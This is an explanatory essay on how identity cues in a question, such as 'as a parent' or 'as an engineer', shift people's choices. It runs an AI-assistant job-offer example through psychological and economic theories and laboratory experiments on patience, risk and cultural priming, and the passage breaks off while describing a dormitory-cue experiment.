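# How identity cues in a question change people's choices, and whether any one self's answer should count most

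## How a question can bring one identity to the fore

Most people belong to several groups and fill several roles, and a question can bring one of these to mind ahead of the rest. An identity cue is any wording or feature of the setting that does this before a person answers. Psychologists and economists have studied whether such cues change people's choices. When someone talks a decision over with an AI assistant, the assistant's opening words may also contain a cue.

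Suppose a user is deciding whether to accept a new job that pays a fifth more than the present one but adds ten hours to the working week. The user has two young children and has worked as an engineer for fifteen years. An assistant could ask "As a parent, would you take it?", "As an engineer, would you take it?", or just "Would you take it?" The job, the children and the career are the same in every version, but the user answers no to the parent question, yes to the engineer question, and "probably" when the assistant names no identity. It is not obvious what this user wants. A way of asking would be a privileged frame if its answer deserved more weight than the answers to the others. People who agree about everything else to do with identity cues can still disagree about whether any such frame exists.

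### Identities, and which one is in mind

A social identity is a person's sense of being a member of a group or the holder of a role. Some writers use the term only for groups. Oyserman, Elmore and Smith (2012), in *Self, Self-Concept, and Identity*, give the psychologist Henri Tajfel's definition, in which a social identity consists of knowing that one belongs to a group, having feelings about it, and knowing how the group ranks against others. Unlike group membership, a role requires a counterpart, as being a parent requires a child. But Stets and Burke (2000), in *Identity Theory and Social Identity Theory*, argue that group and role are hard to separate, since a person always occupies a role and belongs to a group at the same time. The engineer in the example has duties to an employer and also belongs to a profession with its own ways of thinking, so it makes sense to use one term for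 both.

Identification, or how strongly a person holds an identity, differs from identity salience, which is how readily that identity comes to mind at a given moment. Someone may care more about being a parent than about anything else and still not be thinking as a parent while fixing a piece of software. Their identification as a parent is high, but that identity's salience is low at that moment, and a cue such as "As a parent" raises it.

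Sociologists have an older use of the word "salience." Sheldon Stryker, who founded one branch of the field, used it to mean the probability that a person will act on an identity across many situations. Stets and Serpe, in *Identity Theory*, give the example of a man who gives a talk at a professional meeting, on a subject unrelated to families, and works in the news that he has just become a grandparent. On Stryker's account, an identity is more likely to come out when it ties someone to more people and when those ties are closer. Stets and Burke explain that in the momentary sense an identity is either active or not, 1 or 0, whereas Stryker's salience can take any value between. Research on identity cues mostly uses the momentary sense.

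Even when the job question names no identity, the person answering it already has one in mind. It may be an identity with a high standing readiness, which comes to mind without a prompt, or the last half hour of conversation may have brought it to mind. If the user has spent the morning asking the assistant about code, "Would you take it?" could well get the engineer's answer. This is a reason to be cautious about treating the uncued reply as neutral.

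People know far more about themselves than they can think of at once. The part they are aware of at a given moment is called the working self-concept. Thagard and Wood (2015), in *Eighty phenomena about the self*, give the example of a man who might think of himself as an intellectual, a Canadian and an aging father; he will seldom think of himself as all three at once. Oyserman and colleagues go further and argue that people partly construct their identities on the spot, so a choice that feels right for "someone like me" in one setting may not feel right in another. The theory of identity-based motivation starts from this idea.

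They also point out that people feel stable all the same. They compare this to a ship whose owner replaces the planks one by one. The ship goes on doing its job, so it seems to be the same ship. If they are right, the user who answers as an engineer may feel that the answer is their own and not notice that the parent's considerations are missing.

### Naming a value instead of a group

An assistant might instead open with "As someone who values health, would you take it?" This phrase is a value label, a remark that tells people what they value or what kind of person they are, and it names no group or role. Cornelissen, Dewitte and colleagues (2008), in *Whatever People Say I Am That's What I Am*, call the deliberate use of such remarks social labelling, a persuasion technique in which someone makes a statement about a person's personality or values to try to provoke behaviour that fits the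 statement. One of their examples is a line on a product's packaging, "For those who care about their environment", which is close in form to the assistant's phrase, though an assistant may use the phrase without trying to persuade. In the scheme that Stets and Serpe use, valuing health would fall under person identities, the characteristics that set an individual apart, which are separate from roles and groups.

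A value label such as "values health" may work differently from "As a parent". Users can check whether they are parents, but that fact doesn't settle whether to take the job. A parent might refuse it to keep their evenings free or accept it to cover the rent. "Values health" favours refusing, because the job has a longer working week. Nearly everyone values health to some extent, so few people would object to the description, but accepting it doesn't mean they value health above a fifth more pay. Parents also belong to a group whose other members show them what is normal, while people who value health are hardly a group in that sense. Results about parents or engineers may therefore not apply to value labels, or may understate their effect.

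A label doesn't have to be stated outright. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, call an advertisement selected using someone's online behaviour an "implied social label", because the recipient can tell that the marketer has inferred something about them. Something similar may happen with an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. If it says "As someone who values health", the user could take this as a conclusion from things they once said, and give it more credit than they would give a stranger's guess.

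### What an identity cue leaves unchanged

Psychologists already knew that small changes of wording can change a choice. The best-known case is gain-and-loss framing, in which people respond differently to the same outcome when it is described as a loss instead of a gain. Shafir's explanation, in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities* (2003), is that people choose between their mental pictures of the options, and that the mind has no reliable way to form a single picture from two descriptions of one outcome. "Ten more hours at work" and "ten fewer hours at home" would be such a pair.

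An identity cue changes the standpoint from which the user considers the job, without changing how the job is described. Shafir draws the same distinction, noting that a decision maker's salient idea of themselves can shift while the options, procedure and description stay the same. Everyday questions often change both the standpoint and the description. "As a parent, how would you feel about losing ten hours a week with your children?" contains an identity cue and a loss frame, so if the user's answer changed, it would be hard to tell how much either one had contributed.

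New information differs from an identity cue. If the assistant reports that the new employer expects staff to take calls at weekends, the user has learned something about the job and has good reason to reconsider. The phrase "as a parent" adds no such fact, because the user already knew about the children, so a changed answer looks more like inconsistency than learning. The distinction is not perfectly clear, because a reminder can bring back a fact the user knew but had overlooked, such as the after-school club closing at six. The revised answer is then arguably better informed.

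An identity cue also differs from a lasting change in who someone is. Having a first child, for example, can alter a person's priorities for decades. Thagard and Wood classify lasting changes in how people represent and control themselves separately from how people picture themselves at a given time. A cue only needs to change the momentary picture. Someone who has just answered a question as a parent may answer one about software as an engineer an hour later, without their identity as a parent having weakened.

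### Activation, attribution and the expected answer

If an assistant asks a user "As a parent, would you take the job?" and the user says no, the cue "as a parent" could have led to that answer in at least three ways.

One way a question can change a choice is through activation, which brings to mind an identity or value the person already holds. The user thinks of bedtime and the school run, gives the ten hours more weight, and finds the job less appealing. These considerations are the user's own, though the user might have given them less weight an hour earlier.

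Attribution means telling people that they hold an identity or value, whether or not they did before. In a variant of the example, the children are a new partner's, and the user has never thought of themselves as a parent to them. When the assistant says "As a parent", it assumes that they are one. The user may start to see themselves that way and turn the job down because that seems to be what a parent would do. Attribution is easier with value labels, because almost anyone can come to think of themselves as health-minded when someone says they are, whereas a person with no children will reject "As a parent" as a mistake.

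The phrase may instead signal which answer the assistant expects. A user may assume the assistant would mention the children only if they counted against the job. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a social context*, writes that information in conversation comes with a "guarantee of relevance", meaning that listeners assume whatever a speaker brings up is relevant. *The informative functions of research procedures* applies the same reasoning to experiments, where participants usually cannot ask what a question means, so they rely on small cues and may infer more than the researcher intended. A user can ask an assistant what it is implying, but has to notice the hint first.

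A demand effect is a change in people's answers that happens because they guess what the questioner wants to hear. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects* describes the laboratory version as participants distorting their behaviour in a misguided attempt to please the experimenter by confirming the hypothesis. In the job example, the user's answer might have changed without any change in their view of the job.

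A user can also read the identity cue as an instruction about what to leave out. "As a parent, would you take it?" then means roughly "Looking only at your family, does this job seem a good idea?" On that reading, a user who answers no as a parent and yes as an engineer has not contradicted themselves. They have given two partial assessments and have not yet made a decision, so it would be a mistake to treat the two answers as a sign of unstable preferences.

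The answer "no" is consistent with all three explanations. To tell them apart, one has to look at who responds to the cue and how long the change lasts. Activation should have little effect on people who do not hold the identity, and its effect should fade as their attention moves on. Attribution can affect people who did not hold the identity before, and the change may outlast the conversation, provided they accept the description. A signal can influence someone who feels nothing about being a parent, but it should have less effect when that person has no wish to please the questioner and no reason to think the questioner knows better. These are expectations, and the effects can overlap because a single phrase can both remind the user of the children and hint at the right answer.

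### When an assistant stores the reply

Reflective endorsement is approving of one's own desire after thinking about it. Approving of the desire for a job is different from approving of the job. Suppose the user wants the job and realizes on reflection that much of the wish comes from envy of a former colleague's salary. The user may still want the job but wish that envy had less influence. Or the user may find that the wish comes from a love of hard technical problems, and be content to let it guide the choice. Some theories of autonomy hold that a desire is truly a person's own when the person approves of it in this way. A user can answer a cued question quickly without considering whether to approve of the desire behind the answer. Thinking for longer does not guarantee independence from the cue either, because a user who is still thinking as an engineer may approve of the engineer's wish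 for the engineer's reasons.

Suppose the assistant keeps notes about its users, and after the parent question it records "puts family time ahead of pay", leaving out the words "As a parent". Six months later the user asks about moving to a smaller house nearer the office, and the assistant begins, "As someone who puts family time ahead of pay, ..." The assistant has turned what may have been a passing effect of activation into a value label, and the user has some reason to believe the label because it appears to rest on their own words. The problem is worse if the user said no only because that seemed to be the expected answer, since the assistant is then attributing to the user a value that came from its own hint. Every later answer that fits the label will look like further evidence for it.

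Collecting more replies would not necessarily show an assistant what a user wants overall. Shafir doubts that identities become salient at random, since generals decide in settings that bring out the military self and investors in settings dominated by thoughts of money. An engineer who talks to an assistant only during working hours might always answer as an engineer, and the answers would be consistent because they came from the same identity. Shafir thinks choices should reflect the wishes of the self as a whole, whichever identity happens to be salient. By that standard, "said no to the job when asked as a parent" is a more accurate note about a user than "puts family time ahead of pay", and it gives the assistant a reason to ask again.

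## How theories explain the effect of an identity cue on choice

Psychologists and economists disagree about what an identity cue changes when a user refuses a job if asked as a parent but accepts it if asked as an engineer. The cue might change which group's norms the user applies, which reasons the user remembers first, or what the user thinks the choice would reveal about them. These explanations often predict the same answer, so researchers need less obvious cases to tell them apart.

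### Self-categorization theory

The psychologist John Turner and his students developed self-categorization theory between the late 1970s and the mid-1980s. Turner had studied conflict between groups with Tajfel, and now asked how people come to see themselves as group members. Hogg, Abrams and colleagues (2004) write in *The Social Identity Perspective* that people picture a group through a prototype, a loose set of attributes that its members share and that distinguish them from other groups. The prototype is usually closer to an ideal member than to the average one, because it exaggerates the attributes that set the group apart.

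People who categorize themselves as engineers see themselves in terms of the engineer prototype and overlook their individual traits. Turner called this depersonalization. The prototype also includes norms for behavior, so they tend to do what they think an engineer would do.

Which category a person uses depends on its accessibility and fit. A category is accessible if the person uses it often and values it, or if something in the setting brings it to mind. It fits if it matches the similarities and differences in how people are behaving. If the engineers at a meeting all want one design and the sales staff all want another, "engineer" fits well and "parent" doesn't, because people's jobs match the split and their being parents does not. If a category fits badly, people try another one.

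The cue "as an engineer" might work more easily on a user typing to an assistant than on someone in a meeting. The words make the category accessible, the user has no group of people to make sense of, and little in the setting contradicts the category. This is a guess, because the theory grew out of research on groups facing other groups. However, Hogg and colleagues hold that people can act as group members even when alone. They also report that researchers have not settled whether identities based on a relationship with particular people are social or personal. "Parent", for example, could be a social identity, as membership of a large category, or a personal one, as a tie to particular children.

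The prototype changes with the comparison people have in mind. Oyserman (2015), in *Identity-Based Motivation*, describes a study by Tarrant and Butler in which British students thought of themselves as British compared with either Americans or the Japanese. They were more willing to plan healthy habits when compared with Americans, whom they saw as less healthy. Similarly, a user who contrasts parents with childless colleagues may picture a parent as someone who leaves work at five, while one who contrasts parents with teenagers may picture someone who pays the bills. The cue "as a parent" could therefore push two users toward opposite choices about the same job.

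Other psychologists think of the self as a fairly stable structure in memory that guides how people process information in any situation. Onorato and Turner, in *Fluidity in the self-concept*, contrasted this view with self-categorization theory, and predicted that people's habitual picture of themselves would stop guiding them once they were thinking of themselves as group members. But having an identity in mind may not be enough to change behaviour, and Abrams (1994), in *Social Self-Regulation*, warns against assuming that salience affects behaviour directly.

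### Identity-based motivation

Oyserman's theory of identity-based motivation explains some of the steps between having an identity in mind and acting on it. The theory has three parts.

The first part of identity-based motivation theory is that people construct identities in context, so the setting affects both whether an identity comes to mind and what it seems to require. *An Identity-Based Motivation Framework for Self-Regulation* (Oyserman, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which Elmore and Oyserman gave eighth-graders booklets that opened with one of four graphs of real census data. One graph showed men earning more than women, and another showed women finishing high school at higher rates. The other two did not mention gender. The students then described what they expected to be like the following year and what they worried they might be like. Boys who had seen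 the graph of men's earnings imagined more school-focused futures, as did girls who had seen the graph of women's graduation rates.

The researchers concluded that the graphs had changed what being a boy or a girl implied about school. But some students may not have known the facts in the graphs. A boy who learns that men earn well has a reason to expect more from his own career, whatever he thinks boys are like. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about a phrase like "as a parent", which gives users no new information.

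The second part of the theory is that people prefer actions that fit the identity they have in mind. Oyserman's example is a pair of studies in which middle-school students read about either the cost of college or financial aid for it. Those who read about financial aid planned to study more and were more likely to hand in an extra-credit assignment. This too has a simpler explanation, because schoolwork is more useful to a child who has just learned that college is affordable. Another result from Tarrant and Butler is closer to the job question. British students were more likely to plan to cut down on alcohol and salt when they thought of themselves as British than when they thought of themselves as students, even though they had learned nothing new about salt.

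People prefer actions that fit an identity, but Oyserman argues that the identity affects behaviour only if it seems relevant to what they can do at that moment. On this account, thinking "as a parent" should not change which of two code editors a user chooses.

The third part concerns how people interpret difficulty. When a task feels hard, people can conclude that it matters to them or that it is not for people like them, and Oyserman argues that the identity they have in mind influences which conclusion they draw. An extra ten hours of work a week would feel hard to almost anyone with two young children. The user might think that demanding jobs are the ones worth having when the engineer identity is active, but that this job is for someone else when the parent identity is active.

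Oyserman's *Identity‐Based Motivation and the Motivational Consequences of Difficulty* reviews a study in which first-year college students read that college was either the first step towards continued academic success or the beginning of a decline. They then described either the selves they hoped to become at college or the selves they wanted to avoid. Students whose reading matched the self they described (success with a hoped-for self, or decline with a feared one) agreed more that difficulty is a sign of importance and planned to start work sooner.

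The influence also runs the other way. In another experiment, Smith and Oyserman asked college students to recall a time when difficulty with schoolwork had meant that the work was important, or a time when it had meant that success was impossible. The students who recalled importance reported stronger academic identities and did better on a reasoning test. But the researchers had also led these students to believe that they interpreted difficulty this way more often than other people do. Because the experiment combined the memory with this attribution, it cannot show how much effect the memory would have had alone. Oyserman and her students carried out much of the research on the theory themselves.

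### A weighted average of preference and norm

In 2000 the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton proposed that each social category has norms for how its members should behave, and that people are less satisfied when they depart from those norms. *Social Identity and Preferences* (Benjamin, Choi and Strickland, 2008) turned this idea into a small model to guide its experiments on patience and risk. Neither the theory nor the model predicts how far a cue will move someone's choice.

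Let $x$ be the action a person chooses. In the job example it can be the longest working week the user would accept at the new salary. The person's preferred action without any identity considerations is $x_0$, and $x_C$ is the action that the norm of category $C$ prescribes. The strength of the person's affiliation with the category is $s$, which is zero or more. The weight that the category gets in the decision is $w(s)$, a number between 0 and 1. It is zero when $s$ is zero, and it rises as $s$ rises. The person chooses $x$ to maximize

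$$U = -(1 - w(s))(x - x_0)^2 - w(s)(x - x_C)^2$$

Each term is a penalty. The user loses something by moving away from their own preference and something by moving away from the norm, and because the distances are squared, missing by four hours hurts four times as much as missing by two. To find the best choice, set the derivative of $U$ with respect to $x$ to zero:

$$-2(1 - w(s))(x - x_0) - 2w(s)(x - x_C) = 0$$

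Solving for $x$ gives

$$x^*(s) = (1 - w(s))\,x_0 + w(s)\,x_C$$

A person's choice is a weighted average of their own preference and their group's norm. For example, if a parent's own preference is to work at most 40 hours a week, the norm for parents is 30 hours, and that norm has a weight of 0.2, the longest week the parent will accept is 38 hours.

Each person has a usual value of $s$, which corresponds to identification. A cue adds a temporary amount to it, so a user who reads "as a parent" behaves for a while like someone who identifies more strongly as a parent. The weight $w(s)$ goes up and the choice moves towards $x_C$. The rate at which it moves is

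$$\frac{dx^*}{ds} = w'(s)(x_C - x_0)$$

where $w'(s)$ is how quickly the weight rises with $s$. Since $w'(s)$ is positive, the direction depends only on whether the norm is above or below the baseline. If they are equal, the cue does nothing, however much the person cares about the group.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the effect could fade over time, with a fixed fraction of the extra salience carrying over from each period to the next. If half of it carries over every ten minutes, an eighth is left after half an hour.

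In the model, people who identify more strongly with a group do not necessarily respond more to a cue. Suppose "as a parent" raises the parent weight from 0.05 to 0.10 in a user who seldom thinks of themselves as a parent, from 0.3 to 0.6 in a user with a moderate attachment, and from 0.90 to 0.95 in a user who already plans everything around the children. With a baseline of 40 hours and a norm of 30, the longest acceptable week falls by half an hour, three hours and half an hour respectively. The most devoted parent's answer hardly changes because they were already answering as a parent. People who identify more strongly respond more where $w(s)$ curves upwards and less where it flattens out.

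In their 2009 revision of the paper, Benjamin and colleagues add that people whose own preferences are far from a group's norm may identify less with the group. Comparing strong and weak identifiers would then also mean comparing people with small and large gaps between $x_0$ and $x_C$. *The conflicting choices of alternating selves* reports experiments in which cues affected only people who held the identity and identified with it. The model can fit that result if $w(s)$ is nearly flat close to zero, but it could also have fit the opposite result.

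This flexibility makes the model hard to refute. Benjamin and colleagues use it to infer norms they do not know in advance. If a cue makes people more patient, they conclude that the group's norm favours patience. That inference assumes the cue worked by making an identity salient. A user who says "no" because they guess the assistant wants that answer will also move towards the parent norm, and the equation does not include the questioner's influence. Testing the model requires finding out what people think the norm is before giving them the cue.

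### Two identities and one job

Benjamin and colleagues analyse a single category and note that adding others would be straightforward. For the engineer with two children, let $w_E$ and $w_P$ be the engineer and parent weights, and $x_E$ and $x_P$ the two norms. The same derivation gives

$$x^* = (1 - w_E - w_P)\,x_0 + w_E\,x_E + w_P\,x_P$$

Suppose the baseline is 40 hours, the engineer norm is 55 and the parent norm is 30. Without a cue each identity has a weight of 0.2, and a cue raises the weight of the identity it names to 0.5. The new job takes 43 hours a week, ten more than the present one.

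| Cue | Baseline weight | Engineer weight | Parent weight | Longest acceptable week | 43-hour job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 41 hours | Refuse |
| "As an engineer" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 45.5 hours | Accept |
| "As a parent" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 38 hours | Refuse |

The user accepts the job only under the engineer cue. Each cue adds 0.3 to a weight, but the engineer cue has the larger effect because the engineer norm is 15 hours from the baseline and the parent norm is 10. The cues change the answer only for some jobs. This user would accept a 37-hour week and refuse a 50-hour one whichever question the assistant asked, so an experiment that offered only those two jobs would find no effect.

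In the calculation, both identities influence the user at once, but Hogg and colleagues write that only one identity is "psychologically real" in any given situation. If the engineer cue reduced the parent weight to zero, the longest acceptable week would be 47.5 hours instead of 45.5. If the parent cue reduced the engineer weight to zero, it would be 35 hours instead of 38. A researcher could test this by offering a 46-hour job under the engineer cue. The user would take it if the engineer identity had displaced the parent identity, and refuse it if the two were still being averaged.

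The averaging comes from the squared penalties. If the penalty grew in proportion to the distance instead, a person with one identity would stick to their own preference while the identity's weight was below one half and switch to the norm once it was above. Most cues would then have no effect on the person's choice, but a few would have a very large one.

### Which reasons come to mind first

Query theory explains the change without appealing to norms. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed it in 2007 to explain why people who own a mug typically ask about twice as much for it as other people think it is worth. They argued that people work out a value by searching their memory for answers to one question at a time, such as "Why keep it?" and "Why take the money?" Answering the first question makes it harder to recall answers to the second, so whichever side comes first ends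 up with more reasons. Owners begin with the reasons for keeping the mug. The researchers could make the price gap disappear by changing the order in which people considered the two sides.

In the job example, "as a parent" would lead the user to think first of reasons to refuse, such as bedtime and the school run. The reasons to accept, more interesting work and a fifth more pay, would come second and seem weaker than they otherwise would. "As an engineer" would reverse the order. The user has the same information and values in both cases, and may not care at all what other parents do.

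David Hardisty, Johnson and Elke Weber connected query theory with identity in 2010. They asked 898 Americans to choose between otherwise identical products, one of which included a charge for carbon emissions. The researchers called the charge a "tax" for some people and an "offset" for others. The name changed the choices of Republicans and independents but not those of Democrats, and the researchers traced the difference to the order in which people thought of reasons for and against. The study shows that political identity can affect which reasons people think of first. But it is indirect evidence about identity cues, because the researchers varied the name of the charge and not which identity people had in mind.

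### Learning one's values from one's own acts

In *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole assume that people are not certain of their own values. People may feel at one moment how much something matters to them, and later lose touch with that feeling but still remember what they did. So they infer their values from their past acts, much as they would infer someone else's. Since they also care what kind of person they are, they sometimes choose an act partly for what it will let them believe about themselves afterwards.

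Suppose the user thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they are the sort of person who puts family first. They believe such people refuse jobs like this one 80 percent of the time, and other people refuse 40 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, refusing would raise the user's belief that they put family first to 67 percent, and accepting would lower it to 25 percent. If the user would like to be that sort of person, this 42-point difference is a reason to refuse, in addition to any value they place on evenings at home.

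A user who was already 95 percent sure would end up at about 97 percent after refusing and 86 percent after accepting, so much less would depend on the choice. The pull is strongest for people who are unsure. (In Bénabou and Tirole's model the 80 and 40 percent would themselves depend on how much people want to think well of themselves, but the point about uncertainty carries over.)

In Bénabou and Tirole's account, an identity cue can work in two ways. "As a parent" can make the user more aware that the choice reveals something about them, which raises the stakes. A reminder of a past act, such as "you left your last job to be home by six", is evidence about the user's values, so it can also change what they believe about themselves. A value label could do the same if the user thought the assistant knew enough to judge their values. The account therefore covers attribution more naturally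 than the weighting model, in which a cue adds to the strength of an affiliation whether or not the person had reason to believe the description.

### Where the predictions differ

Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the cue the same and changing something else, such as the order in which people list their reasons. If the user reads "as a parent" but has to list reasons for accepting before reasons for refusing, query theory predicts that most of the cue's effect will disappear. The weighting model predicts that the effect will remain because the parent norm is still 30 hours, unless writing the list also makes the parent identity less salient.

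They could also change the norm. Suppose the user learns that engineers in their field now think a good engineer works 35 hours. In the equation, the uncued answer then falls to 37 hours, and the engineer cue, which had raised the answer before, now lowers it to 35.5. Query theory gives no reason to expect this reversal unless the news also changes which reasons the user thinks of first.

If the user's current employer is closing, they have no real choice, so accepting the new job reveals little about what they value. Bénabou and Tirole's account implies that a cue should then have less influence on how the user feels about the job. It also predicts a longer-lasting effect when the user acts on the cue. A user who refuses the job remembers refusing it, and may turn down a business trip the next month because they now think of themselves as someone who puts family first. In the weighting model,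 the extra salience would have faded long before then.

Oyserman and colleagues also predict that drawing attention to a setting's possible influence can change how people respond to the setting, which none of the equations includes. If an assistant said "I mentioned your children, and that may affect your answer", the user might give the parent's considerations less weight, or too little. This prediction can help test whether a cue works unnoticed, but it does not specify which way the answer would move.

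### The baseline nobody observes

The weighting model requires a preference $x_0$ that is free of identity, but a user who gets no cue may already be answering from some identity. If uncued answers look stable, Oyserman and colleagues would say this is because people repeatedly encounter similar settings, which bring the same identities to mind. A similar doubt arises under query theory, because the user has to start with some reason, and no order of reasons is obviously neutral. By contrast, Bénabou and Tirole assume that people have underlying values but know them only imperfectly.

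Benjamin and colleagues can infer the direction of a norm from whether the cue raised or lowered the choice, so they do not need the exact value of $x_0$. Their control group does not give them that value, because people who receive no cue still have their usual affiliations, and the norm already partly shapes their answers. Whether anyone could answer without the influence of any identity is a further, philosophical question.

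In the job example, people with different baselines can give the same answers. Suppose a second person has a baseline of 45 hours instead of 40, and that without a cue their engineer weight is 0.05 and their parent weight is 0.3. Their longest acceptable week without a cue is 41 hours, the same as the first person's. If each cue still raises the weight of the identity it names to 0.5, the longest acceptable week is 45.5 hours with the engineer cue and 38 with the parent cue, again the same as the first person's. If no identity had any influence on them, the person with a baseline of 45 would take the 43-hour job and the person with a baseline of 40 would refuse it, but an assistant that asked all three questions would get the same answers from both.

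## Laboratory experiments on spending, saving, risk and honesty

Experimenters, like an assistant, cannot observe a person's baseline, but they can randomly divide many people into groups so that the average baseline is about the same in each. If the groups then get different identity cues and choose differently, the cues are the likely reason. In most of these experiments, the cue is a short questionnaire that people fill in before making choices that seem unrelated to it.

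### Scholars and socialites

Many college students want to be serious scholars and also want to have fun. *The conflicting choices of alternating selves* (2010), by Robyn LeBoeuf, Eldar Shafir and Julia Bayuk, reports experiments on this conflict, early versions of which Shafir had described in 2003. In one experiment, half of the students answered a survey about matters such as co-ed dormitory bathrooms, which the researchers expected to make them think about their social lives. The other half answered a survey about political issues that affect students, which the researchers expected to make them think of themselves as scholars. Everyone then chose between a serious and a lighter product in pairs such as *The Economist* and *Cosmopolitan*, or the films *Before Night Falls* and *Chocolat*. Students who had answered the political survey picked the serious option more often.

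The political survey may have affected students' choices simply by making them think about politics. *The Economist* covers politics, and *Before Night Falls* is about a Cuban poet whom the government persecuted, so both might appeal to anyone thinking about politics, whether or not they see themselves as a scholar. However, the surveys affected only students who identified strongly with the identities in question, and a plain reminder of politics should have influenced the others too. This result doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, because students who see themselves as scholars may also pay more attention to a political survey.

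The choices were hypothetical, and Shafir describes no group of students who got a neutral survey, so it is unclear whether the political survey made the choices more serious, the dormitory survey made them lighter, or both. Similarly, in the job example, an assistant that asked only "As a parent" and "As an engineer" would never find out what the user says when it names no identity.

Each student also answered after only one survey, so the researchers had to infer conflict within people from a difference between groups. Suppose that 60 percent of students chose the serious option after one survey and 40 percent did after the other. If the groups started out alike, at least 20 percent of students would have chosen differently after the other survey. The true share could be higher, since students who moved in opposite directions would cancel out. The researchers also couldn't tell which students'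 choices depended on the survey. Asking every student twice would help, but students who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent.

### Questions in Chinese and in English

LeBoeuf and Shafir also studied Chinese-Americans who had come from China, Taiwan and other East Asian countries and had lived in the United States for at least five years (15.7 on average). Half received everything in Chinese and answered questions such as where they were originally from and which Chinese landmark they had visited or would like to visit. The other half received everything in English and answered questions about the town they lived in now and an American landmark.

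Earlier comparisons of the two cultures had suggested that Americans prefer to stand out and that Chinese people prefer to fit in and cooperate. The researchers therefore used four scenarios in which participants could show these preferences. Two were choices between an unusual and a traditional car colour, and between a new dish and the usual one at a restaurant. Participants also said whether they would return a favour and whether they would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Shafir reports each person's average score, from 0 for consistently "Chinese" answers to 1 for consistently "American" ones. People who answered in English scored higher, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than three times in a thousand.

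The language of a question can affect answers in ways other than bringing an identity to mind. A person who reads a question in Chinese may imagine a Chinese reader and give an answer that reader would approve of, which would be closer to a demand effect than to activation. A translated scenario may also differ slightly in meaning, for example if "traditional" sounds more flattering in one language than in the other. The landmark questions avoid these problems, but the researchers changed the language and the questions together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. Asking about Chinese landmarks in English would test identity more cleanly.

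In their 2010 article, LeBoeuf and colleagues report that the cultural cues, like the student cues, affected only people who identified with the cued identity. This suggests activation more than attribution.

### Choosing as one self and living with it as another

*The conflicting choices of alternating selves* also reports experiments that varied which identity people had in mind when they made a choice and which they had in mind later, when they evaluated or used what they had chosen. People were less satisfied with their choice if the two identities differed. The user who accepts the new job while thinking as an engineer may therefore be less happy about it that evening, when thinking as a parent while putting the children to bed.

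This has at least two possible explanations. The later self may be worse off, because it has to live with something that suits its interests badly. Or the later cue may change only the rating. Someone thinking as a scholar might give a light comedy a low mark because scholars are supposed to prefer something heavier, and a higher mark the next day at a party. If the second explanation is right, the user's regret at bedtime could be gone by the time they are back at their desk. Researchers could test this by asking the same people about the same choice on several days, in different settings.

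The loss of satisfaction came from the mismatch, so the finding does not favour any particular identity. A film someone chooses as a scholar can disappoint them as a socialite, too. The finding does give people a reason to consider which role they will be in when they live with the result. That works well for a film on Friday night, but less well for a job, which the same person will experience as an engineer during the day and as a parent in the evening.

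### Payment for waiting

Shafir also describes a small trial at a food bank in Trenton, New Jersey. Some of the women who came for food answered questions about what they did for fun, and others about their families. Those asked about their families showed more interest in things like a savings account with a minimum monthly deposit. The difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, which is that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 percent of the time. Shafir calls the results highly preliminary, and the women could say they were interested in saving without committing any money.

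Benjamin and colleagues paid people for their choices. Their first experiment involved 71 Harvard students of Asian descent and 66 white students. Half the students filled in a "background questionnaire" that asked which languages their family spoke and how many generations had lived in the United States. The other half answered questions about the school meal plan and cable television.

Shih, Pittinsky and Ambady had developed the questionnaire for a 1999 study in which Asian-American women did better on a mathematics test after answering questions about their ethnicity than after questions about their gender. Two teams repeated that study in 2014. Gibson, Losee and Vitiello found the predicted pattern only among women who knew the stereotypes about Asians, women and mathematics. Moon and Roeder did not find the pattern.

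The students at Harvard made 46 choices between a smaller amount of money sooner ($3 or $7) and a larger amount a week later. They also made 18 choices between a certain $4 and a chance of winning $8 that ranged from 25 to 76 percent. The researchers then picked one of each student's 64 choices at random and paid the student accordingly. Everyone received a cheque on the spot, post-dated if they had chosen to wait, so patient students did not have to come back for their money.

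The researchers used the choices about waiting to estimate the lowest interest rate at which each student would accept the later payment. A student who turns down $3.05 next week in favour of $3 now, but would wait for $3.30, requires between about 2 and 10 percent a week. For one of the trade-offs between money now and money in a week, the median rate that Asian-American students required was 8.8 percent without the ethnicity questions and 2.1 percent with them. On $3, those rates amount to a little over 25 cents and about 6 cents for waiting a week. Asian-American students who were asked the ethnicity questions also chose the earlier payment 14 percentage points less often. The effect was similar in size for all four combinations of amount and delay.

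Even the lower rate, 2.1 percent a week, would nearly triple money in a year, far more than any savings account pays. The students' answers must partly reflect how little a few cents mattered to them. Benjamin and colleagues point out that similar measures predict smoking, heavy gambling and credit-card borrowing. The choices therefore probably do reflect patience to some extent, but they are very different from deciding how much to save for retirement.

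The white students did not change significantly, and neither group took more or fewer risks after the ethnicity questions. Without those questions, the Asian-American students were somewhat less patient than the white students. Comparing only the two groups would therefore have suggested that Asian-American identity favours impatience, but the effect of the cue suggested the opposite. Benjamin and colleagues explain that the groups at Harvard may differ for many other reasons, including which students get in and which volunteer for experiments.

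The questionnaire may also have increased patience for a reason other than ethnicity. Questions about languages and generations make people think of their parents and grandparents. A student who has just remembered what their family gave up to emigrate might feel that rushing to take $3 is a little childish. The white students answered the same questions and did not become more patient, which counts against this explanation. But a student whose family has been in the country for five generations may have no such story to remember.

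Benjamin and colleagues wanted to know whether the effect was different for students from more recent immigrant families. They could not test this properly because their question about generations was part of the cue, so they had asked it only in the group that got the cue. Anyone who studies identification has a version of this problem. Asking people beforehand how strongly they hold an identity reminds them of it, but if they are asked afterwards, the cue may already have influenced their answers.

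### Race, gender and a result that changed

The second experiment was larger, with 280 students at Temple University and 231 at the University of Michigan. Some stated their race and their opinion on living with roommates of the same or a different race. Others stated their gender and their opinion on co-ed and single-sex dormitory floors. A control group answered questions about living on or off campus. The students then chose between $10 sooner and up to $15 a week later, and between guaranteed payments and gambles.

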